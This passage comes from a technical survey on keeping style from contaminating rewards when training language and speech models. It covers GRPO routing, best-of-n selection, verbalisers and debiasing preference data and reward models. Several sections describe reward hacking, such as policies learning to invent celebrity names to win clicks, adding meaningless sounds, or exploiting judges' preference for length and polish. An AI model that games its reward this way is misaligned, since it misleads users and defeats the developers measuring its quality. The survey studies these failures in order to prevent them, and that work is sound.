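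The SFT examples also came from a model trying to satisfy a rubric, not from transcripts of people talking. But ordinary conversation contains phrases that a judge could mistake for content too. A simulated customer might learn "like I told you, it's on my bill" from real calls, and a judge might wrongly accept this as stating the price. Before using an LLM judge in the second stage, a developer should look for such phrases in the SFT data and test whether adding them to an incomplete answer raises its score.

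### Learning the approach before the delivery

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) used two stages for a task with no single correct answer. They wanted a model to vary how it gave personal advice, comforting some people, challenging others and giving practical instructions when that was enough. Three leading models comforted people in at least 91% of their replies to 1,280 Reddit posts, compared with 46% of human replies.

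The researchers first tried training a 7-billion-parameter chat model on the human replies with SFT. This made the model's approach as varied as people's, but also taught it their faults. Where a human had challenged the writer constructively, between 57% and 68% of the imitations were harsh and unhelpful. In a blind test, 178 people experienced in giving advice preferred the imitations to the original model's replies only about a quarter of the time.

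After SFT, the model had copied the wording of the human replies along with their approach, so the researchers separated the two. For each post, the chat model wrote three ordinary replies and three guided by a reconstruction of the reasoning behind the human reply. An LLM judge chose the reply whose approach was closest to the human's, and the researchers used SFT to train the model on the chosen replies. The model learned when to comfort or challenge from its own text.

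The second stage used GRPO with a reward for quality. Without seeing the human reply, a judge rated each reply for tone, understanding of the situation, honesty about it, potential harm and unnecessary length. This stage raised the match with the human's approach above the 32.6% measured after SFT. Of the 13 training methods the researchers compared, this sequence gave the best combination of approach and quality.

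The model kept the approach through reinforcement learning here, but the reward was related to it. A reply that comforts someone who needs a challenge would probably lose points for tone and understanding. The result supports teaching the approach first and then rewarding something related to it, which is less demanding than expecting the model to keep the approach under an unrelated reward.

In a second blind test, 159 raters expected the model's advice to help more in the long term than the original's, and liked it about equally well at first reading. They also saw more potential for harm in the model's advice, even though its reward had subtracted points for harm. This is another reason to have people check what a judge has approved.

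### Using the reward only to choose

A developer can also train the style with SFT and use the reward model only to pick the best of several outputs. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *PushGen* for phone notifications that advertise videos on the Chinese app Kuaishou. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on more than 70,000 past notifications, labelled with styles such as suspenseful, emotional or practical. For each video, the model writes candidates in several styles.

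A small reward model then predicts which candidate will attract more clicks. The developers trained it on live tests in which different users saw different notifications for the same video. It picked the more popular of two notifications about 74% of the time. In a live trial, the new system replaced 85.2% of the notifications that a much larger model had been writing, and the click rate on the replaced notifications rose by 14.08%.

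Bie and colleagues also explored reinforcement learning against the click predictor but kept it out of the product. Celebrities' names and specific numbers attract clicks, so a policy trained on clicks could learn to add names and numbers unrelated to the video. They consider invented facts unacceptable in notifications, but don't report how often the policy invented them in their experiments.

Choosing among finished outputs is safer in one respect. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model doesn't become more likely to invent a celebrity. But if it already does so in one notification out of 20, a set of 10 candidates will contain at least one invention about 40% of the time, and a set of 64 about 96% of the time. A reward model that gives famous names high scores may well rank an invention first. The developers don't report the factual accuracy of the chosen notifications, so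 we can't tell from the rise in clicks whether this happened.

Selection can therefore exploit a scorer's errors too. To measure this effect, Kumar and colleagues had their original chat model write 64 replies to each of 256 posts. One LLM judge picked the best reply to each post, and a second judge scored that reply. When the first judge picked for closeness to the human's approach, the improvement on the second judge's scores was only 28% as large as on the first's. When it picked for quality, the improvement was 56% as large.

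Some of this shortfall arises because the highest of 64 noisy scores is usually partly luck, which doesn't carry over to a second judge's scores. Training on the same scores averages out more of the noise, since a policy can only learn patterns that earn reward across many prompts. That may be why the two judges agreed much more closely on the gain from 250 steps of GRPO on quality. The training judge's average score rose by 0.38 points and the other judge's by 0.41.

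A developer who uses selection should keep the number of candidates modest and remove any with factual errors before scoring style. For the phone customer, a program could discard every reply with the wrong price, then pick the remaining reply with the best style score. If every reply has the wrong price, the system should generate more rather than send the most natural-sounding one.

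## Spoken assistants that train words and voice separately

A spoken assistant produces its words and its voice as different kinds of token, so a developer can reward them separately within a single reinforcement learning run. Text tokens spell out the reply. Speech tokens encode short stretches of sound, including pitch, pace and emotion, and a decoder turns them into audio. Many models generate both kinds in one stream. The speech translation model in *DuraS2ST* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates four speech tokens for each text token.

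The speech tokens also determine whether the listener hears the words as written. A model can write "forty-nine" and still garble it in speech.

### One advantage for the whole reply

Standard GRPO adds up the rewards for a reply and gives every token in it the same advantage. If the total covers both words and voice, a good voice also raises the advantage of the word tokens, and bad words lower that of the voice tokens.

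Suppose a phone company's assistant gives two replies to a question about the price of its $49 plan. Reply A is "forty-nine dollars" in a flat voice, and reply B is "thirty-nine dollars" in a warm one. Reply A earns 1 for its words and 0 for its voice, and reply B earns the reverse.

| Reply | Shared advantage, equal weights | Shared advantage, voice counts double | Separate advantage, text tokens | Separate advantage, speech tokens |
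|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right, flat) | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| B (wrong, warm) | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

If the price and voice rewards have equal weight, the replies tie and the policy learns nothing from them. If the voice reward has double weight, training makes the words "thirty-nine dollars" more likely because they came with a warm voice. With separate advantages, training adjusts the probabilities of the text tokens based on the price and those of the speech tokens based on the warmth.

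### Routing each reward to its own tokens

Lin and colleagues call their version of this method Acoustic-Lexical Decoupled Policy Optimization (ALPO). They developed it for a Chinese assistant meant to respond to how users feel as well as what they say, and trained the assistant on 140,000 synthetic examples.

They first ran standard GRPO with six weightings, from twice as much weight on the words to 16 times as much on the voice. Giving the voice more weight improved emotional expression but made the text worse, so changing the weights only traded one for the other.

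Lin and colleagues also measured the gradients, which are the changes that each kind of token would make to the model's weights. The gradient from the speech tokens averaged 0.69 times the size of the gradient from the text tokens under standard GRPO, and 1.12 times under ALPO. The voice therefore had more influence on each update under ALPO, but they acknowledge that the ratio can't show whether the two gradients still conflict.

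ALPO uses three rewards. The format reward is 1 if the output has the right structure and 0 otherwise. For the text reward, an LLM judge grades content, tone and conversational naturalness. The speech reward measures how closely the emotion in the voice matches a reference recording and the typical sound of the target emotion. Each reward has its own advantage, calculated within the group as usual. The training loss is

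L = L_format + L_text + L_speech

Each part is the usual GRPO loss, computed with its own advantage and averaged only over its own tokens. The formula has no reward weights to tune and no KL penalty.

The table shows results on 4,200 test questions recorded by native speakers. The first four scores run from 0 to 100. The last column shows how five people rated whole spoken replies to 50 of the questions, on a scale from 0 to 5.

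| Training | Meets the user's intent | Answer quality | Emotion accuracy | Emotion similarity | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.1 | 73.8 | 66.2 | 42.4 | 3.54 |
| Standard GRPO | 79.7 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 48.7 | 4.24 |
| ALPO | 81.6 | 77.8 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 4.72 |

The shared reward did not make answers worse than SFT here. ALPO improved both objectives further, and the listeners' ratings are the best evidence of this. The speech reward measures emotion similarity, so that score was bound to favour methods that train on it well. The answer-quality score came from a judge not used in training, but ALPO's score was only 0.9 points higher than GRPO's on the larger synthetic test set. Lin and colleagues ran each method once, so a difference that small could be chance. In pairwise comparisons by Gemini 3.1 Pro, ALPO and GRPO had almost the same win rate for text (61.1% and 61.0%),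 while ALPO did slightly better for emotion (62.5% and 61.0%).

To find out which part of ALPO mattered, the researchers normalised the rewards separately but applied all the advantages to every token, much as GDPO does. This brought no consistent improvement over standard GRPO, so they credit the gains to the routing. But ALPO also changes the averaging. If a model writes four speech tokens per text token, text gets a fifth of the weight in an average over the whole reply, but half under ALPO. If the comparison run averaged over the whole reply, some of the gain could come from the new averaging.

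### What routing leaves mixed together

ALPO separates words from voice, but not accuracy from style. Its text reward combines content with tone and naturalness, so a charming reply with the wrong price could outscore a stiff one with the right price. For a phone assistant, the developer could make the text reward a simple check of the price. The text advantage would then depend on accuracy alone, and the developer could still train the voice to sound warm.

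The rewards also don't check that the audio matches the text. The judge grades the written words and the speech reward measures emotion, so a model could write "forty-nine" and say something else without penalty. In the role-play speech experiment described earlier, a model rewarded only for delivery learned to add meaningless sounds. The listeners' high ratings suggest that nothing so obvious happened here, but a developer could guard against mismatches by counting the voice reward only when a transcript of the audio matches the text.

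As with HiPLEX, shared parameters also let an update meant for the voice change the words.

Strict routing can withhold credit that a token deserves. An apology is easier to say sadly than a joke, but ALPO gives the words no credit for making the right emotion easier to express.

Deng and colleagues use a less strict version for dubbing, where a translation should last as long as the original speech. "You're right" and "I think you are absolutely right about that" can translate the same Chinese sentence but take very different amounts of time to say. Their model first writes a plan for the wording and its length, then produces the speech. The reward for translation quality applies to all tokens, while the reward for duration applies only to the spoken part. A reply that breaks the required format receives neither reward.

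They exempt the plan from the duration reward so that a good plan doesn't lose credit when the speech runs long, a problem they call cross-modality reward contamination. But wording is one of the main causes of length, and their approach relies on choosing words that fit the time. Because of the exemption, the duration reward doesn't directly train the model to plan shorter wording, so the model has to learn this mostly from SFT.

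A developer can also apply rewards to specific parts of a conversation. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits updates to moments that matter for turn-taking, such as when a user interrupts, instead of spreading the reward over the whole conversation.

### Keeping reinforcement learning away from the voice

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *WavAlign* against applying reinforcement learning to speech tokens. They mention two earlier designs that avoid this, one that blocks gradients from audio tokens and another that trains on a text-only objective. Their own method adds supervised fine-tuning on example speech to keep the voice stable.

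Their main reason is that LLM judges rank content better than they rank voices. They sampled about eight spoken replies to each of 40 prompts from two speech models, then had people and five judges rate content and voice separately. GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, so a judge needs to rank those replies as people do. The average rank correlation with people ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 for content and from 0.09 to 0.51 for voice, depending on the judge and the speech model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied the training reward, had correlations of 0.50 and 0.58 for content but only 0.15 and 0.29 for voice across the two speech models.

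Part of this gap arises because the replies sounded alike, and small differences are hard to rank. The variance in people's ratings of voice was only 36% of the variance in their ratings of content for one model and 56% for the other. But the differences would be just as small in a GRPO run. Judges trained specifically for speech may have other faults. *SDiaReward* (2026) warns that such a judge could score cleaner recordings higher even when the dialogue is worse.

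The method combines SFT and GRPO in a single stage:

loss = (1 − λ) × SFT loss + λ × GRPO loss on text tokens

The SFT part covers both text and speech, so the model learns its voice from examples. During training, the weight λ rises when at least one reply in a group of four is acceptable and the judge's scores are far apart. Before smoothing over time, λ can be at most 0.8 × (variance of the scores) / 4. Scores of 3, 4, 4 and 4 out of 5 have a variance of about 0.19, which limits λ to about 0.04, while scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5 would allow nearly 0.8. The model therefore learns mostly from examples unless the judge's scores differ clearly.

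The researchers tested the method on two speech models. For the first, VITA-Audio, the table shows average scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning and on four tests of vocal expression.

| Training | Knowledge and reasoning | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.0 | 2.55 |
| SFT | 50.7 | 2.59 |
| GRPO on all tokens | 55.4 | 2.43 |
| GRPO on text tokens | 56.2 | 2.56 |
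| SFT, then GRPO | 47.4 | Not reported |
| Combined method | 57.6 | 2.91 |

Training on speech tokens doesn't always harm the voice. GRPO on all tokens made VITA-Audio slightly less expressive but made the second model, KimiAudio, slightly more expressive (from 2.56 to 2.65).

The clearest evidence for leaving speech tokens out of GRPO comes from runs that weighted SFT and GRPO equally and differed only in which tokens GRPO updated. Updating only text tokens gave 52.6 on a set of four reasoning and instruction-following tests and 2.60 for expressiveness, compared with 48.7 and 2.48 for updating all tokens. The gap was wider with a changing weight between SFT and GRPO, where updating only text tokens gave 55.2 and 2.92, compared with 48.8 and 2.50 for all tokens.

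The expressiveness scores warrant some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro provided both those scores and the training reward. In a blind comparison with the original VITA-Audio, people judged the new model's speech more natural in 66.2% of cases and less natural in 20.0%. This result supports the method as a whole but doesn't measure how much the choice of tokens contributed.

The two-stage result counts against the design in the previous section, since SFT followed by GRPO did worse than SFT alone. But the SFT data may be the cause. Chen and colleagues had only about 13,500 examples covering many different skills, and they think training on them overwrote some of the model's reasoning ability. A staged design needs a first stage that teaches the voice without damaging reasoning.

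Their method also leaves style in the reward. The judge scores the audio of each reply, so a warm voice can raise the reward even though the reward is applied only to the text tokens. In the phone example, "thirty-nine dollars" could again become more likely because of how it sounded. Having the judge grade a transcript instead would prevent this.

Lin and colleagues tested a version of this method against ALPO. On the recorded questions, their version scored 72.9 for answer quality and 62.9 for emotion accuracy, both lower than SFT alone. Their SFT model had learned from 140,000 examples of exactly this task, so it was much harder to improve on. They also had a voice reward based on reference recordings, and this reward correlated at 0.68 with people's ratings of emotion. That figure isn't directly comparable with the rankings within a prompt, but it suggests a more useful signal than a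 general judge's opinion. The case for leaving the voice out is stronger when a developer has no reference recordings, and Chen and colleagues accept that better audio judges could change their conclusions.

None of the methods tested here removes style from the reward. ALPO applies the voice reward only to speech tokens. The method in *WavAlign* applies updates only to text, but the voice still affects the score. A text-only objective removes the voice reward if its scorer receives only the text, but the scorer can still reward the wording for style.

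### A separate model for speaking

Developers can remove the style reward altogether by using one model to reason and another to word the spoken answer. In *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*, Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a reasoning model to solve a problem in writing and a smaller "verbaliser" to rewrite the solution so it is easy to say aloud. A speech synthesiser then reads it out. The researchers trained only the verbaliser, using supervised fine-tuning on about 11,500 questions with worked solutions and spoken summaries. They kept the reasoning model frozen, so this training couldn't make its reasoning worse.

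The table compares this arrangement with simpler ways of making Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suitable for speech. It shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics and college science, and the last two columns give measurements of the mathematics answers.

| Method | Mathematics | Science | Words per answer | Characters that can't be read aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 92.7% | 50.7% | 154 | 67 |
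| Prompt asking for speech-friendly answers | 87.6% | 45.1% | 87 | 11 |
| SFT on speech-friendly answers | 68.7% | 22.0% | 45 | 0.04 |
| Separate verbaliser | 92.7% | 47.3% | 44 | 0.02 |

The verbaliser made answers as short and pronounceable as SFT did, while keeping nearly all the accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply with SFT, but only partly because the model was learning a style. The SFT model also gave its short spoken answer directly, without first writing out a full solution, so it could do much less reasoning. A fairer comparison would be with a single model that reasons in writing before it speaks.

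People who listened to answers to 60 questions noticed the verbaliser's brevity most. On the science questions, they rated it 4.07 out of 5 for conciseness, compared with 3.10 for the written reasoning read aloud. On the mathematics questions, the verbaliser sounded about as natural as the written reasoning (4.58 versus 4.55) but was somewhat harder to understand (4.23 versus 4.48).

Even when the reasoning model is frozen, the verbaliser can change its answer before the listener hears it. On the science questions, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 47.3% with a 3-billion-parameter verbaliser and to 42.1% with a 0.5-billion-parameter one, a net loss of about one in six correct answers for the smaller model. Woo and colleagues note that the science questions were difficult and unlike the verbaliser's training data.

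In another result, the opposite happened. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reasoning model, accuracy on questions about Wikipedia facts rose from 18.0% to 22.3% after one version of the verbaliser reworded the answers. The researchers attribute the gain to overlap between the facts in the training and test questions. Rephrasing alone could hardly add 4 points this way, so the verbaliser was probably replacing some wrong answers with facts it had learned. That helped here, but a verbaliser that had learned last year's prices could likewise replace a correct current price with an outdated one.

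### Fixing the price before choosing the words

The safest way to divide the work is to let ordinary code make the decisions. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, where a language model bargains over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. In each round, a fixed rule determines whether the simulated side accepts, walks away or makes an offer, and at what price. The rule includes some randomness and depends on the simulated side's private limit, its urgency and the model's recent offers.

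After the action and price are set, the program chooses a tone, such as positive or negative, and a posture, such as conceding or applying pressure. GPT-5.2 is then instructed to write a brief message that is consistent with the action and price and expresses the chosen tone and posture.

No one trained the wording model for this benchmark, so there was no style reward to exploit. Even if a developer did train it with a reward for casual speech, the training couldn't change the rule that sets the price.

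The wording can still misstate the price. If the rule offers $49, a model trained to sound casual might say "about fifty", despite its instructions. In TERMS-Bench, the other negotiator also receives the price as a separate number, so the official offer would stay at $49, but a phone caller hears only the words. A program should compare any price in the message with the one the rule chose and reject the message if they differ. For a spoken system, it should also check a transcript of the audio.

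Wording can also change the outcome when every price is stated correctly. Zhang and colleagues reran part of the benchmark with the messages hidden, so the negotiating models saw only prices and actions. They measured each model's share of the available gain, which is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Grok 4.20's share rose from 58.8% to 63.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 67.0% to 70.6%, although Claude's increase was narrowly within what chance could produce. In negotiations that ended in a deal, both models' shares rose by about 4 percentage points, and neither increase was likely to be chance.

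Zhang and colleagues think the negotiators overreacted to friendly or pressuring language, for example by conceding too much. The rule then responded to those concessions, so the wording affected later prices without changing the rule. A company that tests its sales assistant on simulated customers built this way could get different results just by changing how the customers talk.

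## Removing style from preference data and reward models

In most of the designs so far, a developer can remove style from the reward by deleting the term that scores it. A reward based on people's preferences between answers has no separate style term to delete. The preferred answers differ from the rejected ones in style as well as factual content, and training picks up both differences.

### How style gets in

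A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A reward model learns from such pairs by minimising

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where r is the model's score for an answer and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows, whatever feature of the answers produces the gap.

Suppose a phone company collects preference pairs to train its assistant. A customer asks the price of a $49 plan. The chosen answer is "You're paying $49 a month, and there's no contract", and the rejected one is "$59". The chosen answer is correct, but it is also longer and friendlier, and the loss doesn't indicate which of these differences made it better. If chosen answers are usually longer, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length.

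In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations ranked by people. Always picking the longer answer would have been right in 66% of the test pairs, and the reward model was right in 70.1%. It picked correctly in 86.8% of the pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but in only 39.3% of those where they preferred the shorter one, which is worse than chance.

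Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. It uses a quantity called the margin:

margin = log [π(chosen) / π(rejected)] − log [π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)]

Here π is the policy's probability for an answer and π_ref is the probability under the model before this training. The margin measures how far training has shifted the policy toward the chosen answer. The loss is −log σ(β × margin), where β plays the same role as in the KL penalty.

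When DPO training starts, the model being trained and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has the same weight. Training on a pair makes its chosen answer more likely and its rejected answer less likely. If "The monthly price of your plan is $49" was correct but rejected for its wording, DPO still makes it less likely.

### Scoring length and discarding the score

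Chen and colleagues tried to remove the preference for length from the reward model itself. They gave it two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. The first term in the loss trained the sum of the two scores to rank the pairs correctly. A second term pushed the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and discouraged the quality score from doing so. A third kept the two heads' weights from overlapping. The length head could then account for the part of people's preferences that length explained. The researchers discarded that head before reinforcement learning and used only the quality score to reward the policy.

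The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while accuracy on the test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students preferred the ODIN policies' answers to answers of similar length from policies trained with a length penalty. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the ODIN policies scored about 34.6%, compared with 33.7–33.9% for policies trained on the ordinary reward model. The difference is six to eight questions out of 817, so discarding the length score barely improved accuracy on this test.

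The reward model still favoured longer answers despite the near-zero correlation. It agreed with people in 82.4% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but in only 45.4% of the others. By these figures, it picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for people. This preference within pairs matters more for training than the correlation does, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, whereas the correlation covers answers to many prompts.

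The method also needs a style feature that a program can measure, such as length. A head for warmth or casual phrasing would therefore need the unreliable style scorer again.

### Reversing the pairs that differ only in style

Yamamoto and Kawahara remove style without naming its features. They wanted a model to answer questions from memory about documents it had recently trained on. To suppress the model's mistakes, they used a reference answer to each question as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. But the model's answers were already correct about two-thirds of the time on one dataset and 85% of the time on another, so ordinary DPO mostly suppressed correct answers that were worded differently from the reference.

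Their method, style-debiased DPO, assumes that each pair's margin is roughly a sum:

margin ≈ factual part + style part

The factual part varies from pair to pair, but the style part is assumed to be constant because the chosen answers all follow one template and the rejected answers all come from one model.

An LLM judge first checks whether each rejected answer gets the facts right. Let p be the share of pairs in which it is wrong. Training treats those pairs in the usual way. In the remaining pairs, both answers are right and only the style differs, so the method swaps chosen and rejected and gives each pair a weight of

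p / (1 − p)

Suppose the rejected answer is wrong in 80 of 100 pairs, so p = 0.8 and the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If each pair's style gradient has size 1 before weighting, the 80 ordinary pairs push toward the chosen style with a total strength of 80, and the 20 reversed pairs push away from it with a strength of 20 × 4 = 80, so the two cancel. The factual signal from the 80 pairs remains, since the other 20 contain almost no factual difference. Dropping those 20 pairs instead would leave the style push from the 80 in place.

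The cancellation is exact only at the start of training. As the margins change, some pairs start to count more than others, and the two groups no longer balance. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore limit how far the policy moves by using a low learning rate or stopping early.

The cancellation also depends on the style difference being the same size in both groups. If the wrong answers in the example differed from the chosen style by 1.5 instead of 1, the ordinary pairs would push with strength 120 against 80, leaving a third of their push uncancelled. Tie training, an alternative, adds pairs with equally good content and picks the winner at random. It doesn't need the two groups to match, but it only weakens the style signal from the other pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara haven't compared the two methods experimentally.

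A high weight also amplifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 4 of the 80 wrong answers. The weight becomes 76 / 24, or about 3.2, and training now favours those 4 wrong answers at that weight. If all the factual differences are equally large, the factual signal falls from 80 to about 63, so a 5% error rate among the wrong answers removes about a fifth of the signal. No person checked the judge's labels in these experiments.

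### What happened to accuracy and length

The clearest results come from AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time. One item is about the footballer Brian Kidd, who played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and then for Arsenal until 1976. The model has to give the right club for the period in the question. The table shows accuracy before preference training and after each method, along with the average answer length.

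| Model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accuracy before | After DPO | After style-debiased DPO | Words before | Words after style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% | 6 | 272 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% | 7 | 33 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73.4% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% | 10 | 10 |

Ordinary DPO did the most damage where the largest share of rejected answers was correct, as the theory predicts. The new method improved all three models. Each result comes from a single training run, but most of the differences are large.

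The gain is less certain on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. Accuracy was 56.2% before preference training and peaked at 59.2% during training with the new method. Ordinary DPO reached at most 56.8% across nine combinations of learning rate and data filtering, and SamPO, a version of DPO that corrects only for length, reached 57.3%. But the new method's best scores varied across three runs (59.2%, 59.9% and 56.6%), and the average at the end of training was 56.8%.

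Yamamoto and Kawahara credit the reversal for the improvement because accuracy was only 55.8% without it. However, the version without it also used twice the learning rate, and the full method reached only 56.6% at that rate. A fairer comparison is with DPO at the lower rate after dropping the pairs the judge considered correct, which reached 56.1%. Accuracy with the reversal was still about 3 points higher, though in a single run.

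The method also changed style considerably. On QuALITY, the average answer grew from 28 words to 200 at the best point in training. The prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, which the original model usually left out and the new one included. On the 443 questions that only the new model reliably got right, its reasoning typically contained the answer. So some of the improvement may come from writing out the reasoning rather than from removing style from the training signal. The Gemma result is better evidence for the method, because accuracy rose by 23 points while the average length stayed at 10 words.

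Some of the extra length comes from the model failing to end its answers. Training on a reversed pair makes the reference answer less likely, including the token that ends it, and in early runs the model could no longer stop. The researchers excluded that token from the calculation, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Llama's answers on AToKE have a median length of 10 words but average 272, mostly because of runaway answers, one of which repeats the same sentence 113 times.

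A developer could use this method to keep preference training from suppressing correct prices that are phrased differently. It wouldn't preserve a conversational style the model had already learned, so the developer would have to measure style and length afterwards.

### Masking style features inside the model

Another approach is to find style in the model's internal activity. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning, such as "dashes and em-dashes in text". They froze Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and trained a small adapter to strengthen or weaken these features at one layer. The adapter learned from preference pairs using SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model.

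A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. Style features covered things like punctuation, lists and formatting, while "alignment" features covered honesty, safety and ethics. The researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured how much of its progress on the preference loss disappeared. Much of what the adapter learned from the preference data was evidently formatting. For the smaller model, switching off the style changes undid about 58% of the progress, and switching off the alignment changes undid about 1%. For the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%.

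They then trained new adapters that could not change the style features. The table includes the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model.

| Model | Adapter | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | None | 55.77 | 53.45 | 8.48% |
| 2B | Ordinary | 56.10 | 7.05 | 0.98% |
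| 2B | Style features masked | 60.13 | 1.97 | 2.93% |
| 9B | None | 61.02 | 75.73 | 34.71% |
| 9B | Ordinary | 62.08 | 0.00 | 0.20% |
| 9B | Style features masked | 62.80 | 18.57 | 5.57% |

Masking raised both models' TruthfulQA scores, though the larger model gained less than a point. It also raised the larger model's AlpacaEval win rate from 0.20% to 5.57%, but that model won 34.71% of the time without any adapter. The adapters had badly damaged both models' writing, and masking repaired only a little of the damage. On mathematics, masking helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one.

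The TruthfulQA gain is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. This version of the test scores the probabilities a model assigns to ready-made answers, so a model can do well without being able to write a coherent reply. When the researchers fine-tuned all of the smaller model's weights on the preference data without masking, it scored 61.35, higher than with the masked adapter. Masking the same number of randomly chosen features would help show whether the gain came from masking style in particular, since any mask limits how much an adapter can disrupt.

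### When style is only part of the problem

The methods above and the rephrasing test on mathematics solutions all treat style as separable from the rest of an answer. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested how well this separation works inside eight reward models. They used 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one designed to fool a reward model, for instance by citing a fake authority or leaving out a necessary caveat. The models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs.

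A reward model of this kind turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes its score as w · h, where w is a fixed list of weights. For each type of flaw, the researchers took pairs where the model preferred the flawed answer and averaged the difference in h between the two answers to get a direction. They then removed those directions from w, without further training, so that moving along them no longer raised the score.

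To see how much of the problem was style, they estimated a style direction by comparing the longest and shortest good answers. They split each flaw's direction into a part along the style direction and a remainder, then removed different parts. The figures below are average changes in how often the models preferred the good answer, on the types of flaw the removal targeted.

| Direction removed from the reward model | Change in percentage points |
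|---|---|
| Style only | −0.81 |
| Remainder only | +5.32 |
| Whole direction | +16.67 |

Removing style alone helped little on average, and the effect on individual models ranged from −15.36 to +8.58 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that interacting directions cause the problem, rather than style or any other single feature.

The large jump in accuracy from removing the whole direction doesn't require an interaction, though, because accuracy changes only when the order of the two answers does. Suppose a flawed answer scores 3 points more than the good one, and that removing style would cut its lead by 1 point and removing the remainder by 2.5. Either change alone leaves the flawed answer ahead. Together the effects add up to 3.5 points, which puts the flawed answer half a point behind, so the pair counts as correct.

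The researchers tested these edits on pairs in which the flawed answer matched the good one in length, structure and register, so a style direction based on length had little to correct. The result is stronger evidence against relying on one crude measure of style than against removing style in general.

But the full edit didn't help with style problems either. In the benchmark's separate category for polished answers that hide errors, which the edit did not target, accuracy fell for four of the reward models, rose for three and stayed the same for one. The average change was about −1 point. The researchers didn't train a policy with any of the edited reward models, so it is unclear how well the edits would work when a policy is trained to maximize those models' scores.

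### Shorter answers, more confidence, fewer facts

Removing one style preference can also make another problem worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on the scores of a standard reward model, minus a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each.

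| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change, so the model probably retained its factual knowledge. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused them to change.

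A reward model gives higher scores to several features that tend to occur together, so changing the reward for one affects the others. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. For example, a length penalty discourages hedges such as "I think, but check your bill" because they add words. This leaves confident wording, which reward models tend to score higher.

A simplified model in the paper makes the mechanism precise. Answers vary in length, confidence and accuracy, and the learned reward adds up all three, although only accuracy matters. The policy trains to the best balance between reward and the KL penalty. Taking length out of the reward then changes the average level of each other feature by

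−(covariance of the feature with length) / β

where the covariance describes the answers of the model before reinforcement learning. Suppose that its longer answers tend to be less confident and more accurate, with covariances of −0.3 and +0.2. With β = 1, removing the reward for length raises confidence by 0.3 and lowers accuracy by 0.2. Rewarding length had also been rewarding the accuracy that came with it. If longer answers were less accurate instead, the same correction would raise accuracy.

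The result therefore depends on the starting model as well as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scoring a fixed set of test answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. In their proof, four starting models produce four different outcomes, but every such test gives the same results for all four.

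They found a similar gap in a published method for removing length bias. The method cut the average correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the length bias was larger than before. In one case, using the corrected scores to choose among several solutions to mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

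The GRPO experiment doesn't show that removing a length bias generally reduces accuracy. The researchers set the penalty by hand and didn't match it to the reward model's preference for length, so it may have penalized useful detail as well as padding. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and shortening the answers may have reduced accuracy directly. A developer who checked only answer length would have missed the drop in accuracy and considered the correction a success.

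### Testing the policy as well as the reward

Lamparth and colleagues recommend four checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias from a reward:

1. Train a policy briefly on the corrected reward, or use the reward to pick the best of several answers, and measure the true quality of the results.
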